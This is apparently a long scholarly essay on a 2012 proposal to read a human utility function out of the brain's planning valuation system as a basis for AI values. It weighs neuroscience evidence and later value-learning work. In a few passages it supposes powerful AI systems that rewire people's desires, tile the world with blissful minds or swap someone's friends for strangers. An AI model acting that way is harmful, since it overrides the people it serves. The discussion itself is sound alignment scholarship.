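# Extracting a Human Utility Function from Neuroeconomics as a Basis for AI Values

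## The 2012 proposal and the three valuation systems behind it

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent that chooses consistently can be described as maximising the expected value of that number. Neuroeconomics studies how brains compute the values on which choices depend. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute (a research group concerned with advanced AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), suggested that neuroeconomics might uncover such a function in humans. He reasoned that people might choose inconsistently because the brain has several valuation systems, which influence choice by assigning values to options, and these systems conflict. One of them might be consistent on its own. If so, researchers who could measure its values would have a starting point for the values of a powerful AI.

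Muehlhauser suggested the idea in a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He and his colleague Louie Helm repeated it in a book chapter, *The singularity and machine ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012). The institute's own copy of the chapter has minor changes and a different title, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*.

### Why human choices don't supply a utility function

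The chapter concerns a future AI with enormous power that pursues exactly what its utility function over states of the world specifies. Small errors in specifying that function therefore have large effects. A machine built to maximise pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny minds, each repeating one blissful experience, and one built to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want things that are easier to provide. Muehlhauser and Helm expect such rewiring partly because an individual's preferences are incoherent, so no possible world could satisfy them and the machine would do better by rewriting them.

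In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences are coherent, in the sense of obeying a few axioms, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One of these axioms is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa. If she prefers cocoa to tea instead, no utility function can represent her preferences, because tea would need a higher utility than coffee, coffee a higher utility than cocoa, and cocoa a higher utility than tea. The theory also assumes that framing makes no difference, so two descriptions of the same outcomes with the same probabilities must get the same rank.

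People fail this second requirement badly. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked respondents to imagine a disease that threatened 600 lives. When offered a programme that would save 200 people for certain or one with a one-third chance of saving everybody, 72% chose the certain option. Other respondents read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% chose it. No utility function for lives saved fits answers like these. An economist could always write down a function that assigns 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else, but she couldn't learn from it what the person wants.

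Asking people directly doesn't avoid the difficulty. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked them to pick the more attractive face, and then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the men didn't notice the switch and explained why they preferred a face they hadn't chosen.

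*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as their extrapolated wishes agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition in Yudkowsky's sense is for box B. Any such extrapolation has to start from some record of what people value now, and Muehlhauser hoped to find that record in the brain.

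### Three ways of valuing an action

Muehlhauser took his account of the brain from *Models of Value and Choice*, a 2011 chapter by the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan, and quoted it at length. Dayan describes three systems, each of which assigns values to the options an animal or person faces.

The planning system, which neuroscientists also call model-based, predicts what an action will lead to and evaluates those outcomes. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide the model that it needs into transitions (how likely an action is to lead from one situation to another), outcomes (which food lies where) and utilities (how desirable each outcome is to the animal at the moment, which for a food pellet depends on hunger). For a single action the calculation is

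Q(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, P(outcome | a) is the probability of an outcome given that action, U(outcome) is the utility of the outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Evaluating sequences of actions this way takes a lot of computation. Daw explains in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that a move's value depends on the value of the later moves it makes possible, so the planner has to work through a branching tree of futures. An animal with three options at each of ten steps has 59,049 routes to compare.

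The habit system, or model-free system, avoids the search by storing how well an action has paid in the past. After each try it adjusts the stored value:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term r is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves the stored value. The difference between the reward received and the reward expected, (r − Q), is the reward prediction error. Daw notes that the rule appeals to neuroscientists partly because the brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons closely resemble this error signal. Because the rule summarizes the whole history of an action in one number, choosing takes little computation, but the number doesn't record what the reward was.

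Muehlhauser's LessWrong post mistakenly says that the habit system, too, learns a model of transitions and outcomes and then stores the results. Daw explains that such methods are called "model-free" because they neither learn nor use any representation of the transitions or the rewards. The contrast between the systems depends on this difference, because a system with a model of outcomes could notice that an outcome had lost its value.

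The Pavlovian system triggers inborn approach to, or withdrawal from, stimuli and whatever predicts them. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe its responses as powerful but inflexible, and specified in advance by evolution. Dayan and Berridge (2014) distinguish the system by the fact that a cue elicits the response regardless of what the response achieves.

Dayan's illustration, which the post repeats, comes from an experiment with chicks. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks one at a time into a straight runway with a food cup that moved whenever the chick did, in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as the bird, so they could still reach the food by walking towards it. For the other half, the looking-glass group, the cup moved twice as far, so they could reach it only by walking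 away from it. The ordinary group reached the food on 94% of trials when all the visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 99% when the cup moved alone. The looking-glass group mostly chased the cup down the runway and reached it on 22% and 35% of trials, over a hundred trials each.

The chicks behaved as a Pavlovian system would, which may be why Dayan picked this case. But the experiment didn't test for such a system, and Hershberger explained the behaviour differently. He thought a chick steers by feedback, moving to make its chosen object look larger, and that the apparatus had reversed that feedback. He regarded the approach as instrumental behaviour, the kind that animals perform for its results, and had designed the experiment partly because earlier demonstrations involved only reflexes. One chick reached the food on 54 of its last 60 trials by sidestepping along the runway with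 its head up and its eyes off the cup, though it went back to chasing whenever it lowered its head too early.

### The spoiled cheese

Dayan also gives an example in which an animal learns to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese. Adding numbers to it shows how a preference could exist in the brain but not appear in behaviour.

Suppose that pressing the lever yields cheese with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, that cheese is worth 10 to the animal, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The planning system values a press at 0.8 × 10 = 8. The habit system learns the same value by raising its stored value after each press that yields cheese and lowering it after each press that doesn't, until the increases and decreases balance. They balance at 8 because, on average, four presses in five then produce an error of +2 and one produces an error of −8, so the average error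 is zero.

Now the cheese spoils, and the animal learns this away from the lever. Cheese is worth −5 to it, so the planning value changes at once to 0.8 × (−5) = −4. The stored value stays at 8 because the habit system revises it only after the animal presses the lever and experiences the result, which it hasn't done since the cheese spoiled.

What the animal does depends on how the two values combine. Nobody knew in 2012 how the brain does this, as Muehlhauser says in the post, so take the simplest possibility, a weighted average with a weight of 0.4 on planning and 0.6 on habit:

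0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 8 = 3.2

The result is above zero, so the animal presses the lever for food it doesn't want. If it then eats the food, the value stored in the habit system falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value will on average have fallen far enough after six presses for the animal to stop.

An observer who sees only the pressing would conclude that the animal likes the cheese. Someone who knew more could do better. Given the combined value of 3.2, the weights, and the stored value of 8, she can subtract the habit system's share and rescale:

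(3.2 − 0.6 × 8) / 0.4 = −4

Dividing by the probability of 0.8 then gives the utility of the cheese, −5. This is a small example of the extraction Muehlhauser had in mind. It requires a good deal of knowledge, including the weights. If she wrongly assumed the weights were equal, she would get −1.6 instead of −4 before the division, and a larger error of the same kind would give her the wrong sign.

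### The argument, premise by premise

The post opens with a supposition. Suppose people break the axioms because three valuation systems disagree, suppose we would reject two of them on reflection, and suppose the third looks something like a utility function. The last main section of the chapter makes much the same case at more length. Put together, the argument runs:

1. People's choices are inconsistent, so no utility function over outcomes fits them.
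2. The choices are inconsistent because several valuation systems contribute to them and give competing valuations.
3. The planning system's valuations are more consistent than the choices, and may amount to something like a utility function.
4. People who understood their own neurobiology would, on reflection, endorse the planning system's valuations and disown those of the other systems.
5. Neuroscience can predict when the other systems overrule the planning system, and by how much.

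Researchers may therefore be able to extract a person's utility function from the planning system, even though economists working from behaviour alone have failed.

The first premise is uncontroversial. The second is less secure than the cheese example makes it look. Muehlhauser and Helm's own example of inconsistency is the framing effect, but the behaviour that distinguishes the systems is more like lever-pressing, and neither text traces a framing effect to habit or to Pavlovian approach. It's hard to see what stored value a respondent would have for an imaginary epidemic. Competition between systems surely causes some inconsistency, but the argument works only if it causes most of it.

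In their third premise, Muehlhauser and Helm say only that extraction may be possible if the planning system's judgments are more consistent than the person's choices. In the post, Muehlhauser says nobody yet knows whether the system "really uses anything like a coherent utility function."

They support the fourth premise by arguing that planning takes a lot of computation, so our ancestors first evolved simpler ways of valuing actions, which they call "blind" and "stupid" beside the planning system. Neuroscience offers a better reason to favour the planning system than this argument, which can sound like mere prejudice in favour of deliberation. According to Daw and colleagues, the planning and habit systems use different methods to estimate the same quantity, the long-run value of an action. If so, the habit system has no competing set of values. When the cheese spoils, the habit system's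 8 is an out-of-date estimate of a value that the planning system has right, so disowning it is not arbitrary.

This defence has limits. Daw and colleagues point out that a planner that can't search the whole tree has to leave out branches and may miss rewards or dangers, so in some circumstances the stored value is more accurate than the planned one. The defence also doesn't easily extend to the Pavlovian system, because that system's responses don't depend on how well they have worked for the individual. Muehlhauser reports that Yudkowsky worried that love and friendship might turn out to belong to the systems we had thrown away.

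With their fifth premise, Muehlhauser and Helm turn an observation about brains into a method and depart from earlier work in computer science.

### Random error or predictable bias

Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, had already addressed the problem of choices that no utility function fits. Standard learning methods assumed that the decision maker was consistent, and when this was false they might find only a trivial function, such as one that gives every outcome the same value. Nielsen and Jensen assumed instead that the decision maker has a true utility function and that inconsistent choices are random deviations from it. One of their two algorithms learns from a batch of observations, and the other adapts as preferences change. In their tests, both converged towards the true function from very small sets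 of observations. Muehlhauser and Helm credit them with the first computationally tractable algorithms for learning a utility function from possibly inconsistent behaviour.

Muehlhauser and Helm keep the idea that a true utility function underlies human choices, but they explain deviations from it differently. They attribute these errors to the habit and Pavlovian systems, whose effects a neuroscientist could in principle predict case by case.

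Random errors cancel out over many observations, but a habit pushes the same way every time. In the cheese example, an observer who treated the animal's behaviour as preference plus noise would see the value of pressing settle at 3.2, divide by 0.8, and conclude that spoiled cheese is worth 4. More observations would only make her surer of it. A method that allowed for changing preferences would presumably record a fall from 10 to 4, which is in the right direction, but the true value is negative. So if Muehlhauser and Helm are right about where inconsistency comes from, data on choices alone can mislead however much of it there is, and facts about the brain would help correct the error. If most inconsistency is closer to random slips, Nielsen and Jensen's method is adequate and needs far fewer resources.

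### What Muehlhauser and Helm claimed for it

Neuroeconomics appears twice in the chapter, first as evidence that human values are complex. Economists since Milton Friedman had said that people behave only "as if" they maximised utility, so it was a surprise, Muehlhauser and Helm write, when neuroscientists found neurons in the primate brain whose firing rates encode the expected subjective value of the available actions. The values behind those firing rates result from an interaction of habit and planning. The brain may also build up a thing's value from separate values for each of its properties, and it usually encodes value relative to a reference point that shifts, for instance with what a person looks at or believes she owns. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that values as the brain encodes them are dynamic, complex and hard to specify.

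A few pages later, Muehlhauser and Helm treat the same research as a reason for hope, because it offers data that armchair philosophy lacks. The two views are consistent, since one valuation system can be orderly even if the combination of systems is a mess. But the hopeful passage addresses only part of that mess. It presents the competition between systems as something researchers could subtract, without ever saying that shifting reference points belong to the habit system. If the planning system has them too, subtracting habit leaves them in place.

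Both texts present the idea tentatively. Muehlhauser puts "maybe" in the title of the post. He writes that "at a glance" he might embrace an extrapolation of the planning system's preferences as his own values, and that it is too early to tell whether any of this will help with CEV, though he finds it a little promising. His one bold claim is that the three-system account is part of the leading theory of human choice, and readers asked him for evidence of that. In the chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm claim only that each person *may* contain something like a "hidden" utility function, and they call extracting it "only a preliminary step". They add in a footnote that the way brains encode preferences might also make it easier to combine those of different people. They leave open how to extrapolate the extracted values, whose values to use, how far different people's values would converge, and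 whether a self-improving machine would keep those values.

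## Whether the brain has a separate planning system to read values from

The extraction in the cheese example worked because the planning and habit systems each produced a separate value, and the brain combined the values only when the animal chose. If the brain mixes them earlier, an observer can't simply subtract one from the total, and if it doesn't compute values at all, there is nothing to extract. By 2012 neuroscientists had good evidence for separate systems, though a paper that Muehlhauser and Helm cite had already complicated that evidence.

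### Value neurons and lesions

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while macaque monkeys chose between juices. *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (Harvard University, 2007) describes the design. The monkeys generally preferred grape juice to apple juice but would take apple if they were offered enough of it. A monkey offered one unit of grape or three of apple might take each half the time, which implied that it valued grape three times as much. Some neurons responded to the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever juice it was. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis describes two other groups of cells in the same region, one that responds to the value of each offer and one that responds to which juice the monkey picked. The laboratory reports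 that many later studies replicated the findings.

A neuron that tracks value could in principle belong to any of the three systems. An imaging experiment by Valentin and colleagues, reviewed in Dolan and Dayan's *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), gives one reason to link these neurons to planning. People learned that two actions produced two different foods, then ate one food until they wanted no more. Afterwards they chose the action for that food less often, and activity for that action also fell in part of the orbitofrontal cortex. A stored value would not have changed, because the experimenters delivered no food during the test.

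Lesion studies in rats use the same logic and a set-up like the cheese example. After experimenters make the food unpalatable, moderately trained rats press the lever less, while rats with long training keep pressing it. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum (the outer part of a structure deep in the brain) stay goal-directed however long they train. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part, makes rats habitual early in training. Since each lesion removes one kind of behaviour and spares the other, a single mechanism is unlikely to produce both.

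Human imaging comes closer to what Muehlhauser wanted. In another experiment that Dolan and Dayan review, Wunderlich and colleagues trained people heavily on some choices and had them plan through a branching tree for others. When people then chose between a familiar option and a planned one, activity in the caudate, which corresponds roughly to the rat's dorsomedial striatum, tracked the planned value. Activity in the putamen, the counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, tracked the stored value. Both did so whichever option the person chose. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the chosen option, so that activity alone wouldn't show which system the value came from.

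O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, judge that the neural evidence supports "at least partly distinct" systems for planning and habit. The word "partly" matters for the proposal because a lesion can show that planning survives without habit, but not whether an intact brain keeps the two systems' values separate.

### The two-stage task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, with 17 people who each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, the person chose between two options. Each option led to its usual second screen 70% of the time and to the other option's screen 30% of the time. On the second screen, the person chose again and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

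Suppose option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. Someone picks A, gets the blue screen, and wins. The habit system favours A next time because A was the choice that came before the win. The planning system instead raises its estimate of the blue screen. If that estimate rises by 0.2, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the planning system shifts towards B. After a common transition, both systems shift towards the same option, so only rare transitions distinguish them.

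People's choices showed signs of both habit and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but a rare transition weakened this effect, as expected from planning. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that took a weighted average of the two systems' values, the median weights were 61% on habit and 39% on planning, very close to those in the cheese example. The weights varied a good deal between people, and the middle half had planning weights between 29% and 59%.

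Activity in the ventral striatum reflected errors in the predictions of both the habit and planning systems, and the planning system contributed more in people whose choices showed more planning. This activity usually follows a reward prediction error, which researchers had assumed came from the habit system alone. If so, the activity should not have depended on the layout of the task, even in people who were planning. Daw and colleagues found a similar but weaker mixture in the medial prefrontal cortex, and wrote that their results "challenge the notion of a separate model-free learner". The evidence was less clear when they looked only at how the previous trial affected the striatal signal. They found no reliable effect of planning on average, although the effect was again larger in people who planned more.

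Muehlhauser and Helm could find this experiment somewhat encouraging. It used about four hundred button presses per person to separate two contributions to choice in ordinary people and estimate a weight for each person. But the separation came from a mathematical model of the task, and neither of the brain regions reflected only one system.

Daw and colleagues' explanation makes the planning system harder to isolate. They suggested that the planner's errors might help train the habit system, which would then store the actions the planner selected and carry them out later without planning. This fits the lesion results, because each system could still work alone. Dolan and Dayan also review a behavioural experiment that suggests the two systems cooperate in this way rather than compete.

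In the cheese example, such training would spoil the subtraction. Suppose that after the cheese goes bad the planner lowers the habit system's stored value from 8 to 2, though the animal hasn't touched the lever. The combined value is now

0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 2 = −0.4

and the animal rightly stops pressing. An observer who assumes that only experience with the lever can change a habit still subtracts 0.6 × 8, and gets (−0.4 − 4.8) / 0.4 = −13 where the true planning value is −4. She would conclude that the animal finds the cheese more than three times as bad as it does. She could correct for this if she knew how much training had taken place, but that is one more hidden quantity to estimate. On the other hand, if habits are largely memorised plans, people have less reason to disown them, and the fourth premise of the argument matters less.

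### Planners who misunderstand the task

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, doubt that the habit system contributes much to these choices. As they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had set out to study habits but got results that neither system could explain, with rewards sometimes having a negative effect. They decided that their participants had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects in a physical system. The evidence of habit disappeared with the new instructions.

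They then used simulations to show how a pure planner could look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. A participant who misunderstands the task may draw the wrong lesson from a rare transition, and the standard analysis will count her mistake as habit. They also found that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways. The analysis can also mistake habit for planning. Their earlier paper, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), showed that under some versions of the design, a pure habit learner produces the pattern usually used to identify planning.

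If planning drives most choices, researchers have less influence from other systems to subtract, and behaviour is a better guide to the planner's values than Muehlhauser feared. But more of the inconsistency must then also come from the planner, which weakens the argument's second premise, that inconsistency comes from conflict between systems. Subtracting the habit system's influence would not remove these errors.

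This does not necessarily prevent researchers from extracting a muddled participant's values, because her probabilities are wrong but her utilities may be fine. She is like Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants the diamond but asks for the wrong box. Researchers would have to measure and correct her beliefs, which any value extrapolation would require anyway. But correcting beliefs is different from subtracting a rival system, and neither of the 2012 texts explains how neuroscience would do this correction.

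Other experiments suggest that habit is more than a by-product of confusion. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (2022), Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task without explaining how it worked. At first the volunteers repeated whichever choice had just earned a reward. After three sessions of 300 trials, only 10 of the 67 showed clear signs of planning. The researchers then explained the task to some of the volunteers who still weren't planning. In the next session, 21 of the 41 who had heard the explanation planned, compared with 1 of the 16 who hadn't. The researchers also tested three models of planners with mistaken beliefs, and all three fitted the uninstructed choices worse than the standard models did.

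Even in the first session, these volunteers pressed the next key about a tenth of a second faster after a common transition than after a rare one. So they had learned something about where their choices led, but this knowledge didn't yet affect what they chose. Researchers who want to read someone's planning system therefore can't assume it evaluates every choice she makes. They would have to ask about options whose consequences she understands.

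Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found in *When models matter* that the balance also depends on recent experience. Their 140 students chose between spaceships that always flew to the same planets, and had practised the routes beforehand. For one group, the pair of spaceships usually changed from trial to trial, so it helped to work out which ship in the new pair went to the better planet. For the other group, the pair usually stayed the same, and repeating the last successful choice worked about as well. Both groups then took the same test, and the first group planned modestly more (an effect size of 0.4). The weight in the cheese example is therefore not fixed for each person, and researchers would need to measure it in the setting where they meant to use it.

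### Pavlovian responses that use a model

The Pavlovian system is harder to set aside than the 2012 texts suggest, because it may share knowledge with the planner. Dayan and Berridge base this claim on an experiment in which a lever came out of the wall just before rats received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled another lever that came out before sugar water.

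Later the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic salt deprivation, a state the animals had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it nearly as eagerly as the sugar lever. They hadn't yet tasted salt in this state, so a stored value would still have been negative. The rats must therefore have predicted the salty taste itself and valued it according to their present need. Yet the response was Pavlovian, since the lever wasn't salty and nibbling it achieved nothing.

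Dayan and Berridge add that if the planner values outcomes using memories of how they felt, a rat may need to taste the salt again before the planner's estimate changes. If so, the Pavlovian system in these rats was more up to date than the planning system, and a researcher who discarded it would have missed that the animals now wanted salt. They also mention a proposal that Pavlovian fear of punishment prunes the planner's tree of possible futures. In that case, the system that Muehlhauser hoped to remove would already have influenced the planner's valuations. Some Pavlovian responses are less flexible, however. In some experiments, a cue for food continues to motivate an animal after the food has become worthless.

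### Whether the brain computes values at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain doesn't, by default, give each option a value on a common scale and compare those values. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to assign a value to either. She can take the orange if she is thirsty and the car if she has to travel. When options are close, she can pick at random, repeat an earlier choice, or compare them one feature at a time until some difference decides it. Psychologists have shown that feature-by-feature rules reproduce many of the known oddities of human choice, including some circular preferences, without calculating any values.

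Hayden and Niv give several reasons to distrust the neural evidence. Neurons that appear to encode value may instead encode attention, planned movements or vigour, all of which tend to rise with value. Different ways of measuring a person's values give different answers, which would be odd if she were consulting a single internal scale. And if a researcher explains every change in choice as a change in value, the concept of value no longer explains anything. They allow that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but they think it more often learns directly which action to take.

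If they are right, the planning system could be separate and still contain no utility function. It might predict that one action leads to an orange and another to a car, then choose between them by a rule that applies only to that pair. Researchers could record the decision, but they would have no number to apply to other choices.

One way to test whether the supposed value signals drive choices is to interfere with them and see whether choices change. Padoa-Schioppa himself told WashU Medicine that the 2006 discovery didn't settle this, because value signals can guide many kinds of behaviour besides choice. His later paper *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) concludes that they do, and Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, extend the claim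 to the step at which the brain compares the options. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of the region while mice chose between juices. The relative value of the juices then changed erratically and choices became more variable.

Studies in rats conflict. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) found that switching off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not change rats' economic choices, as they had earlier found for the outer part. The inactivation did disrupt the same rats' performance on another task, so the method was working. But Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum for a different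 economic task. In the lesion studies, rats also needed the dorsomedial striatum for goal-directed choice, which is some reason to think that economic valuation and planning share a circuit.

On balance, the orbitofrontal cortex probably helps determine at least some choices between goods, which counts against the idea that its value signals are mere by-products. But Hayden and Niv could accept that the region matters for choosing between juices in a laboratory and still deny that people value careers, friendships and oranges on one scale.

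### Habits without values

Recent work on dopamine supports part of their view, at least for habits. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum followed what they call an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly the sound had predicted that action. If the sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.7 and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.3, whether or not a reward follows.

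The dopamine signal shrank as the mice learned, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference to it. When the researchers triggered extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a mouse chose, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice on later trials. In their computer model, a system that learned only in this way never mastered the task, because it repeated its early random choices. It needed a second system that learned from rewards. Once the second system had found the right responses, the first stored them and gradually took over. The mice fitted this pattern, since switching off the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training and a growing effect later.

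If human habits work the same way, the 2012 account is wrong to describe habit as a competing valuation. A habit's strength would not represent how good the outcome is. This might make extraction easier, because the signal that trains repetition occurs in a different place from the one that tracks reward. But it doesn't isolate a planning system, because the reward-based component in the model of Greenstreet and colleagues learns from reward prediction errors and does no planning. Their result instead divides what Muehlhauser called the habit system into two parts.

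The newest evidence points towards mixing at that boundary. Daw and colleagues had warned that brain scans can't show whether the planning component in the striatum comes from dopamine or from something else. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine directly in rats that first learned that one neutral cue predicts another. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting these cues before any reward was involved. Later, in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum), it reflected value that the rats could only have inferred by linking the cues together, with support from the orbitofrontal cortex. So dopamine itself seems to carry the kind of information a planner uses.

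### What would settle it

An experiment could test for a separable planner by combining existing methods. Researchers would train two groups to press a button for the same snack, one briefly and the other for weeks, and then let everyone eat the snack until they wanted no more. The heavily trained group should keep pressing, but a signal that belongs to the planner should fall at once, and by the same amount in both groups. The caudate is the obvious place to look for this signal, given what Wunderlich and colleagues found. The signal should also stay the same when researchers shift people towards or away from planning, as Held and colleagues did, and when a tempting picture of the snack appears.

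If the signal passed these tests, researchers could read the planner's values without first working out how much habit to subtract. If every candidate signal instead varied with the length of training, as the striatal findings of 2011 might suggest, they would have to separate the systems with a mathematical model, and the accuracy of their answer would depend on that model. The worst result for the proposal would be if researchers then temporarily suppressed the habit circuit and the planner's values for the snack changed. Those values would depend partly on habit, and no method of subtraction could recover the values the planner would have computed by itself.

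## Which quantity in the brain would be extracted, and whether data can identify it

Even if researchers could record from the planning system without interference from habit, they would have to choose which quantity to record. The brain contains several that could be called a person's values, and these can differ.

### Reward, learned value and pleasure

The cheese example assumed a utility for the cheese. A reader of Muehlhauser's 2012 post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, asked where the planning system gets its final goals. In reinforcement learning theory, on which Dayan's account rests, these goals come from a reward function, which determines what a learner treats as good or bad in itself. Other things acquire value because they lead to reward. If a meal has a reward of 10 and a restaurant voucher gets someone the meal nine times in ten, she learns to value the voucher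 at 9, though its own reward is 0.

Pleasure may be yet another quantity. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on distinct neural processes, so an intervention can suppress one and spare the other. Stimulating one part of the ventral striatum also makes animals enjoy their food more without making them eat more of it.

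One commenter worried that Muehlhauser's post considered wanting but ignored liking. A machine built on the planner's values might then create a world we desire now but won't enjoy later, especially if much of our fun comes from instinctive and Pavlovian actions. The reply was that, on reflection, we would want redesigned minds that enjoyed getting what we wanted. Someone then asked why that was better than learning to desire what we already find pleasant. Another reader imagined Kelly, who craves a pickle milkshake she would find disgusting, and asked whether to warn her, change her tongue, remove the craving or let her drink it and learn.

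Anyone who gives this reply concedes much of the objection. If people's minds have to change before they can enjoy what their planning systems choose, those choices were a poor guide to what is good for them as they are. Kelly's case is easier, because she may only need to know how the milkshake tastes. The objection matters most when someone knows all the facts and still wants what they don't like, as an addict might.

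Targeting pleasure directly would bring back the problem of the pleasure-maximising machine. Muehlhauser and Helm describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, so a machine could add it even to the sensation of lying motionless on the ground.

### The case for innate reward

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, suggests testing any set of values that an AI might learn from a person by asking whether a life that scored highly on those values would be good for her. He applies this test to a person's reward function, which he defines as her inborn disposition to treat stimuli as good or bad when she learns. Food, sex and some social contact count as good, and injury and illness count as bad. Ice cream, books and particular friendships aren't included, because people have to learn to value them.

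Butlin regards the reward function as a person's most fundamental values, since her other values depend on it and on her circumstances. A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include good relationships, if high social reward requires real friends. It might include knowledge and achievement too. Psychologists argue that people want to learn, explore and play for their own sake, and some researchers explain this by supposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

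Reward also appeals to anyone in Muehlhauser's position because, if the planning and habit systems learn from the same reward function, researchers who could read that function wouldn't need to separate the two systems.

Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. First, in the standard theory, reward reaches the learner from outside, but an animal must infer from its perceptions how rewarding a situation is and then generate the reward signal itself. The learner is then only part of the brain, and electrical stimulation could give that part a high-reward life. Second, nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, a pleasant life in Robert Nozick's experience machine, which feeds its user simulated experiences, would score very well. Third, people may not have a single reward function. Their learning systems might use different ones, or reinforcement learning might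 be a poor model of how people value things.

Butlin's examples also suggest that a machine that served only the reward function could replace someone's friends with equally agreeable strangers, if particular friendships aren't in that function.

The proposal in *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) requires less of neuroscience. Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The mammalian part includes attachment, anger, playfulness, anxiety and love, which researchers can study by comparing brains and behaviour across species. An AI that learns values by observing people must begin with some rough assumptions. The mammalian part could supply better ones, which would let the AI learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They imagine an AI that starts with mammalian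 values and gradually learns the rest from the world's literature and films.

This plan tolerates errors because the machine keeps correcting its first guess. But the machine would have to learn how one person's values differ from another's mostly from behaviour, the source Muehlhauser hoped to improve on. The plan also starts from inborn emotions, some of which Muehlhauser might have discarded as Pavlovian. If Sarma and Hay are right, Yudkowsky had good reason to worry about losing love and friendship.

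### Values as learned concepts

Sotala complains that earlier proposals, including Muehlhauser and Helm's, lack a satisfactory account of what human values are. In his account, the mind forms concepts that group situations in which it has received rewards, and people learn to value those concepts for their own sake. The brain may store this value partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that accompanies a thought. Sotala gives liking priority over wanting because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

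Sotala thinks such concepts would explain what a bare ranking of outcomes can't, such as why it made sense to change American property law when aeroplanes arrived. The law had given landowners control of everything above their land until Congress made the airways public, a change the Supreme Court upheld in 1946. Sotala suggests that this made sense because the owners lost little of what they had valued in owning land. A machine that knew only their old preference for unlimited ownership could not have inferred this.

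Sotala's account covers phobias as well as particular friendships. In one of his examples, a person who fears snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then becomes anxious about zoos, and then about any occasion when someone might suggest going to one. Sotala takes this spread as evidence that affect stores learned value. It is also a reason for caution in extracting values, because the person's only objection to zoos is that they contain snakes.

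### When means look like ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this confusion can do. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

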